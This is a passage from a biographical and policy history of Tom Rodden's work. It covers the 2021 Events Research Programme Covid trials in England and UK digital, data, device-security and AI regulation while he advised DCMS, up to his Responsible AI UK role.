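Inside the venues, 370 monitors measured carbon dioxide every two minutes in 179 spaces. People breathe out carbon dioxide, so a high reading means they are breathing a lot of air that others have exhaled. More than 750 temporary cameras recorded over 9,300 hours of video, which researchers used to study how people moved, how close they stood and whether they wore masks.

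Accounts of the programme's size differ. Lister counts 31 pilots, made up of 120 separate events or performances, with over two million people attending. Marteau and colleagues also put attendance at around two million. The University of Nottingham has reported 37 events and over five million people. Lister's own lists for the three phases have 34 entries, or 39 if each of the six Euro 2020 matches in Phase III is counted separately. Such differences in counting are unlikely to account for three million extra people, so two million is the safer attendance figure.

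### What the trials found

Phase I produced 28 known cases among some 58,000 people. Eleven of those infected may have been infectious at an event, and the other 17 may have caught the virus there or at around the same time. The low case count is limited evidence of safety because only 15% of participants returned both PCR tests, and the share ranged from 3% to 61% between events.

In a statement at the start of the programme, published in *Events Research Programme* (2021), the Science Board had warned that the first events were too few and too limited in design to provide direct evidence on transmission. The virus was rare that spring, so a useful estimate needed very large crowds and a comparison group of similar people who had stayed away. None of the planned studies had such a group.

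An example with invented numbers shows how little Phase I could detect. Suppose one person in 1,000 would have caught Covid that week anyway. If 15% of 58,000 people returned their tests, researchers would expect about nine cases. If the events had raised everyone's risk by half, researchers would expect about 13, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of four.

The scientists who planned the programme had drafted a better design, a large randomised trial, but nobody ran it, possibly because it looked too hard to organise. The board also asked for incentives to return tests, because more people had returned them where organisers offered something in exchange. Officials worried that incentives might be illegal, a concern that proved unfounded, but there was no time left to resolve it.

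Phase III used a self-controlled case series, which compares each infected person with themselves at another time and did not depend on everyone taking extra tests. Researchers studied people who had attended an event and tested positive in the national testing system within 16 days. An infection caught at the event would most likely show up between days 3 and 9, so they compared the rate of positive tests on those seven days with the rate on the other nine.

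An audience with 90 positive tests over the nine comparison days, an average of ten a day, would be expected to have about 70 over the other seven days if the festival added no risk. A count of 119 over those seven days would mean the rate was 1.7 times as high. Because each person is compared with themselves, lasting differences between people, such as age, cannot produce a false result.

About 1.7% of attendees with available data tested positive during the 16 days. This figure includes infections unrelated to the event. At mainly outdoor events without seats, mostly music festivals, the rate of infection rose 1.7-fold (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 1.89). The researchers found little sign of added risk at mainly outdoor events with full or partial seating, or at the indoor theatres they studied.

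The festival result is a solid measure of what happened to people who went, but it doesn't show what caused the extra infections. They may have come from the crowd, shared transport or several days of camping and drinking with friends. The results for seated events are also specific to the summer of 2021, when much of the audience was vaccinated and everyone was supposed to show some proof of their Covid status.

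Average carbon dioxide stayed below 800 parts per million in 170 of the 179 monitored spaces, which suggests that the spaces were generally well ventilated. Entrances, toilets and refreshment stands were more crowded than the overall size of a crowd would suggest. About half of people wore face coverings where they were required, and 18% did so elsewhere.

The programme also lost a lot of data because of problems with consent, a subject Rodden had studied at Nottingham. For Phase III, the ethics committee required organisers only to tell ticket holders in writing that attending meant taking part in research. Two organisers asked for signed forms anyway. At one event, with over 300,000 attendees, fewer than 5% signed, and at another, with around 350,000, 17% did. Researchers could not use the records of anyone who had not signed, even if that person had simply ignored the form, so they lost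 the data of more than half a million people. The organisers of a European football tournament had sold many tickets before the programme began and did not tell the buyers about the study.

### The critics and the reopening

DCMS published the Phase I findings on 25 June 2021, after Phase II had ended. Wembley was then preparing to admit 60,000 fans to the Euro 2020 final, more than had attended all nine Phase I events combined. At the press briefing, a reporter asked Rodden whether the scientific case for holding the match as planned had strengthened or weakened. According to Research Professional News' *Results from first phase of Events Research Programme show low case numbers*, Rodden replied that "we can identify risk, and we can balance those risks", and that this had fed into decisions to increase capacities in stages.

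That did not answer the question. The cameras and monitors had helped to identify risky places within a venue, so the first half of the claim was fair. But Phase I had not measured how much the virus spread, and balancing a risk requires some idea of its size. Jon Deeks, a biostatistician at the University of Birmingham, had made a harsher criticism two days earlier. He said that the medicines regulator had not authorised rapid tests for deciding who could enter an event, and that the government was getting round this by calling the final research.

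In July, scientists including some of the programme's own researchers took the argument further in the *Statement On The Misuse Of The Events Research Programme* from Independent SAGE, a group of scientists that gave public advice during the pandemic separately from the government's committee. They suspected that ministers had already decided to hold prestigious events with large crowds and were using science as a "fig-leaf". They pointed out that later phases had begun before the results of the first were published, and that officials had done nothing visible to correct headlines that treated a lack of evidence as proof of safety. They asked for results before each new phase, study plans published in advance, and a role for scientists in press briefings and choosing events.

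Their claim that the Science Board had no input into which events took part was too strong. Lister says the board agreed the Phase I list. Marteau and colleagues, who sat on the board, say that ministers, councils and organisers were also involved in the choice, and accept that it did not reflect scientific needs alone. They also confirm part of the complaint about delay. The government had handled the Phase I report as a policy document, so it needed ministerial approval before publication. An interim report had gone to the Prime Minister in April, before Phase I finished.

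The way England reopened supports the critics. It lifted most restrictions on 19 July 2021, with no legal duty to show a test, wear a mask or monitor the air at events. Phase III still had six days to run, and DCMS did not publish its results until 26 November. Marteau and colleagues could see no effect of the available evidence on how nightclubs, matches and festivals reopened. This does not prove that ministers had made up their minds before the trials began, but they did not wait for the best results.

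The trials had more influence on how organisers ran events afterwards. Lister credits them with shaping official guidance on ventilation and crowding, and the government's plans for compulsory Covid passes. They also exposed practical problems, such as queues growing while people typed in passwords on weak mobile signals. At the Euro 2020 final, stewards stopped checking passes for a time because they feared a crush. In October 2021 Rodden co-chaired a review of the public health lessons. It found that the research had not considered what people would otherwise have done, such as spending several evenings in a crowded pub, which might be less safe than going to a festival.

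Marteau and colleagues still think the greatest mistake would have been not to run the programme. They contrast it with the national Test and Trace service, which had a budget of £37 billion and no study of whether it worked. This is a fair defence of the ERP as research, but it does not address the complaint about how ministers used it.

The ERP resembles the "in the wild" studies at Nottingham, since in both, researchers put a system into real use and watch how people cope with it. Neither Lister nor Marteau and colleagues connect the two, and Lister names no Nottingham team in describing the programme. The programme's scientific plan came from a working group that SAGE's specialists on the spread of the virus had organised with DCMS, and the NHS's technology unit studied how people used the Covid pass. Rodden's background may have influenced the design, but that is an inference from the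 resemblance and his place on the board, and epidemiologists and ventilation engineers had their own good reasons to work in real venues.

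## Digital and AI regulation and the return to Nottingham, 2019 to 2026

Rodden also advised DCMS while it was writing new rules for technology companies. In *International research leader Prof Tom Rodden receives CBE in New Year Honours*, the University of Nottingham credits him with helping to shape regulation on online harms, cybersecurity and emerging technologies, including AI. A speaker profile from the Alan Turing Institute makes a similar claim about AI, but it is probably not independent evidence, because speakers often supply their own profiles.

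Neither source gives an example. A CSA's advice to ministers usually stays private, so the claim is hard to check, and the lack of a public record doesn't disprove it. The dates help a little in assessing it, because some of the main decisions came before Rodden arrived or after digital policy had left his department.

Nottingham also credits him with setting up research programmes on connected devices, internet regulation and the use of data and AI in government. This claim is more specific, and the work is closer to what a chief scientific adviser normally does. DCMS did fund such research, including a report on emerging risks from connected devices by PETRAS, a partnership of 12 universities. *Tom Rodden*, a profile on the website of REPHRAIN, a research centre for online privacy and harm, describes his DCMS post but mentions no role at the centre.

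### Online harms

In April 2019, three months after Rodden joined DCMS, the department and the Home Office published a white paper that proposed a legal duty of care for companies whose users share content online. The duty would apply to a company's systems more than to individual posts. For example, if a video service kept recommending self-harm videos to teenagers, the regulator would ask whether the company had assessed that risk and what it had done about it.

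The law took more than four years to pass. *Regulating online harms* (Woodhouse, 2022) lists two government responses in 2020, a draft bill in May 2021 and further changes in early 2022. Ministers chose Ofcom, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, to enforce the rules. In November 2022 they dropped the most disputed part, on content that is legal but harmful to adults. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, a month after Rodden left DCMS.

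One of the last arguments was about end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Impact Highlights* (2023) describes *Everything in Moderation*, a project on this problem that gathered evidence with the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation. The bill gave Ofcom the power to make companies scan messages for child abuse material. Critics said that any scanning defeats the purpose of encryption, and WhatsApp said it would stop serving UK users if it had to comply. Child protection campaigners feared that encryption would hide abuse from the police. Parliament kept the power, though ministers said Ofcom could use it only once suitable technology existed. No known policy document on online harms names Rodden, though ministers would naturally want a computer scientist's advice on such a question.

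The Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute's contributions went mainly to Parliament. It lists no response to the 2019 white paper. Jiahong Chen, a Horizon research fellow in IT law, appeared before the MPs who scrutinise DCMS on 13 October 2020, and the institute lists a joint response on the draft bill in September 2021.

That summer the exams regulator, Ofqual, had used an algorithm to adjust the grades of pupils whose exams the government had cancelled, and ministers had to abandon the results. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Chen said that anyone planning to use an algorithm for decisions this important should first assess its effects and consult the public. Before the system affected anyone, people could then argue about whether it was fair to use a postcode or an app's step count. Chen also wanted regulators to have enough staff and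 skills to examine new data-sharing schemes from the start.

Another witness, Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute, raised problems with consent other than unreadable contracts. Tennison pointed out that a company can use consenting people's data to make guesses about similar people who refused, which clearer terms would not prevent. Tennison also raised the difficulty of data about a shared household, which the Databox faces too.

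### Security rules for connected devices

Manufacturers used to ship many internet-connected cameras and other household devices with the same password. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over large numbers of them by trying a list of common factory passwords, then used them to flood websites with traffic. Buyers might never notice their cameras taking part in such an attack, so they had little reason to pay more for secure ones.

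DCMS published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines in October 2018. In May 2019 it proposed to make three rules compulsory:

- every device must have a unique password
- the manufacturer must provide a public contact for reports of security flaws
- the manufacturer must state the minimum period for which the device will receive security updates

The third rule requires manufacturers to be open about updates, but not to provide them for any particular length of time. DCMS's preferred option was a compulsory label showing whether a device met the three rules. Shops could still sell a device that failed, as long as the label showed that it had failed.

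Horizon replied on 4 June 2019, when Rodden had been at DCMS for about five months. The table compares McAuley, Koene and Chen's *Response to Consultation on the Government's Regulatory Proposals* (2019) with DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020).

| Question | Horizon, June 2019 | DCMS, early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Should the law set security rules? | Yes, because self-regulation has failed and does not cover imports | Yes |
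| Are three rules enough? | No, the law should require most or all of the 13 guidelines | Yes, to begin with, and more should follow |
| Should devices carry a label? | Yes, if they meet all 13 guidelines, but no labels for devices that fail | No label for now, though shops may have to give buyers the information |
| Should there be exceptions? | Yes, for example for devices that have no password | Yes, the other ten guidelines need some flexibility |
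| Would compliance cost much? | Very little for responsible firms, since existing law already requires most of the measures | More evidence needed |
| Who should enforce the rules? | Trading Standards, the local consumer protection service | Undecided, because existing agencies have other priorities |

The two sides agreed that voluntary measures had failed and that one set of rules could not fit every device. Both also rejected labels for insecure devices, partly for different reasons. McAuley and colleagues thought such a label would make a dangerous product look acceptable, while DCMS doubted that manufacturers would label their own goods this way. The government did not change its position on Horizon's main request, which was to require far more than three guidelines.

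DCMS received 60 responses and did not name the respondents. It mentions one who wanted all 13 guidelines to apply only where they were relevant to the product. This may well be Horizon, whose closing point was very similar. Several other respondents also wanted more than three rules, and many suggested Trading Standards, so Horizon's reply supported arguments that others were making too.

A second round followed in summer 2020. McAuley, Haddadi and colleagues (2020) replied as individual academics in *Response to the Government's Call for Views*, though Horizon lists the response among its own. Hamed Haddadi had led the 2015 Databox paper. The group wanted the rules to cover laptops, desktop computers and smartphones, and asked manufacturers to publish how long devices would receive updates, in a form that software can read. A home router could then warn the owner when support for a camera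 ended, or restrict its internet access. They also suggested that the regulator keep a list of trusted independent testers.

The UK government's *Government response to the call for views* (2021) included smartphones but left out laptops and desktop computers, although 62% of the 53 respondents to the question on laptops wanted them included. The government reasoned that sellers often build or alter computers to order, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for the finished product. It did not propose machine-readable update periods. It wanted the power to make independent testing compulsory for riskier products but had no plans to use that power at first.

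Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and the device rules took effect on 29 April 2024, according to the UK government's *Secure by design*. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, a national regulator, enforces them. All three rules come from the code that DCMS published before Rodden arrived. He may have influenced which devices the law covers or the research behind it, but his name does not appear in either of the government's replies.

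Horizon continued to work on the subject. It had answered another DCMS call, on incentives for cybersecurity, in December 2019. In June 2022 McAuley, Crabtree and colleagues submitted *Response to Call for Evidence* (2022) to the Commons committee that oversees DCMS, for its inquiry "Connected tech: smart or sinister?". The committee's report, *Connected tech* (UK Parliament), covered device security and the use of smart devices to monitor or harass a partner. It came out in August 2023, and the government replied in November, after Rodden had left.

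### The data strategy and data protection

Culture secretary Oliver Dowden launched the National Data Strategy on 9 September 2020 with a 12-week consultation (Dowden, 2020). The strategy aimed to make more data available across the economy, improve how government used it and keep it flowing between countries, while keeping the public's trust. It provided a framework for later decisions but did not itself change the law.

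In *Response to the consultation on The National Data Strategy*, McAuley, Edwards and Chen (2020) neither agreed nor disagreed that the strategy had the right priorities. They wanted the government to keep the GDPR's standards after Brexit and enforce them better. They argued, partly on commercial grounds, that an international company would rather follow one set of data rules than build a separate product for Britain, and that weaker British law might lead the EU to restrict transfers of personal data. They also wanted public bodies to publish their data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation examines the risks of a planned use of personal data.

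They cited the Databox as an example and suggested that price-comparison services could also do their calculations on the customer's device. For public data, they preferred to give controlled access through software interfaces rather than hand over whole copies, because the owner could then record who used which data. They admitted that a public body could also use such controls to withhold information it ought to release.

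McAuley and colleagues were less sure about the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to which ministers had referred the earlier questions about auditing algorithms. They questioned whether it was needed when so many similar bodies existed, and wanted evidence of its achievements before the government gave it a legal basis. This is a little surprising, since Koene had co-written a research summary for the Centre the year before. The government never gave the Centre a legal basis, and renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024.

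In October 2020 Horizon also answered a DCMS review of who may bring data protection complaints. McAuley, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Response to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport's Call*, argued that charities should be able to act for people who had not asked them to, especially children. Their evidence came from 27 UnBias youth juries with 273 participants, many of whom felt they could do nothing about how companies used their data. The juries support the claim that some young people won't complain for themselves, but they can't show that charities' cases would improve companies' behaviour. The government decided in February 2021 not to change the law.

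A much larger consultation, "Data: a new direction", followed in September 2021. DCMS wanted to reduce the burden of the GDPR on business. Among other changes, it proposed ending the requirement for impact assessments, and it asked whether to remove people's protection against fully automated decisions. The consultation drew almost 3,000 responses, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*, and Horizon submitted one of them.

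Two reform bills failed before Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. The Act kept impact assessments and allowed more automated decisions, with safeguards such as the right to ask a person to review the result. It also treats a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved. A clerk's approval without any real review would probably not count as meaningful involvement, which narrows the gap that Horizon described to MPs in 2017. The Information Commissioner had already taken a similar view in guidance, so the change did not necessarily come from Horizon.

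McAuley had a more direct route into digital competition policy as a member of an expert panel that the Chancellor had commissioned and the economist Jason Furman led. In March 2019 the panel made six recommendations, including a specialist unit to deal with powerful technology companies, and the government set up the Digital Markets Unit in 2021. A panel member has much more say than someone answering a consultation, though McAuley shared that influence with the rest of the panel.

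### Outside interests

Horizon was sending evidence to a department whose chief scientific adviser, Rodden, had helped to found the institute and still held a chair at Nottingham. Keeping a university post was ordinary for a chief scientific adviser. Lucy Chappell, who advises the health department, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she spends 80% of her time in government and 20% as a professor of obstetrics (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Another witness, Tamsin Mather of the Ministry of Defence, said that advisers on secondment bring independent challenge and outside contacts.

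The Civil Service Code forbids officials from using their position to further private interests, and the accompanying management rules require them to declare relevant business interests to their department. Rodden's public declarations for SAGE and the event trials included his Nottingham chair. Horizon's responses to DCMS had the university's name at the top, so officials could see the connection. These documents don't show whether he read Horizon's submissions or took part in decisions about them, and there is no evidence that he gave them special treatment.

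### AI policy and the move to DSIT

In July 2022 DCMS, the business department and the Office for AI published a policy paper on a "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation. They proposed that existing regulators apply six principles in their own fields, with no new AI regulator or general AI law. The principles covered matters such as safety, transparency, fairness and the right to challenge a decision. For example, the medicines regulator might ask for clinical evidence about a program that reads scans, and the financial regulator might check whether a lender could explain why it refused a loan.

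The approach lets regulators use what they already know about a field, and the government can change guidance faster than it can amend an Act. But a product may fall between two regulators or outside all of them. A general-purpose language model is a particularly difficult case, because its developer may not know whether customers will use it for medical advice or marketing. The principles also had no legal force of their own.

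Rodden was better placed to influence this policy than any other that Nottingham credits to him. He had been at DCMS for more than three years and had previously led on AI for UKRI. The principles resemble Horizon's earlier evidence, but this is weak support for his influence because many governments and companies had published similar lists by 2022. No known policy document on the paper names him.

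On 7 February 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It took over online safety, telecoms, cybersecurity, data and AI from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and the transfer was formally completed on 3 May 2023 (DSIT, 2025). Rodden stayed at DCMS until September, although most of the digital policy he had been appointed to advise on had moved to DSIT. The reorganisation doesn't seem to have been his reason for leaving, because the University of Nottingham had already announced his next post on 19 January. DSIT relied on a national technology adviser until it appointed a chief scientific adviser, Chris Johnson, in 2024.

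DSIT, rather than DCMS, published the AI white paper on 29 March 2023. It reduced the six principles to five and left existing regulators in charge. Ministers planned to legally require regulators to consider the principles, but in February 2024 they decided not to do so for the time being. The government also set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but cannot compel developers to hand them over.

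The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Britain still had no general AI law, though companies had to follow existing rules on data, product safety, discrimination and consumer protection.

### Back at Nottingham

As Pro-Vice-Chancellor, Rodden is responsible for Nottingham's research across all subjects and for carrying out its research strategy. He also chairs the executive management team of Responsible AI UK, a national research programme that UKRI launched in 2023 with about £31 million. RAi UK's *Professor Tom Rodden CBE FRS FREng FBCS FACM* calls him the "incoming" Pro-Vice-Chancellor, so he probably became chair around the time he left government.

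Responsible AI UK funds research teams that combine computing with law, social science and other fields. It also funds training and international partnerships. Its larger projects study AI in health care and policing, and how people without technical training can check AI systems for harm. It grew out of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, which UKRI launched in June 2020 to study machines and software that act with little human control, such as drones.

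Gopal Ramchurn, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, led the hub and then became chief executive of Responsible AI UK. *Human-agent collectives*, which he wrote with Rodden and others in 2014, discussed when people should trust software and who is accountable for it, and both programmes took up these questions. In May 2023, while Rodden was still at DCMS, Horizon and the hub sent joint evidence to the competition regulator's review of large AI models. McAuley, the hub's deputy director, became chief operating officer of Responsible AI UK the following month.

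Rodden has made few public remarks on AI, and those have been general. When he received his CBE, he told the University of Nottingham that he had always been passionate about resolving "the challenges rapidly emerging technologies present in society", but he did not say what he thought of Britain's AI rules. He also thanked his colleagues and called research a team effort.

He may have more direct influence on universities as a main panel chair for the 2029 Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of their research. Its results help to decide how the government shares out about £2 billion a year. Main panels oversee groups of subject panels and keep their standards consistent. In the previous assessment in 2021, panel members had to leave discussions of their own university's work.
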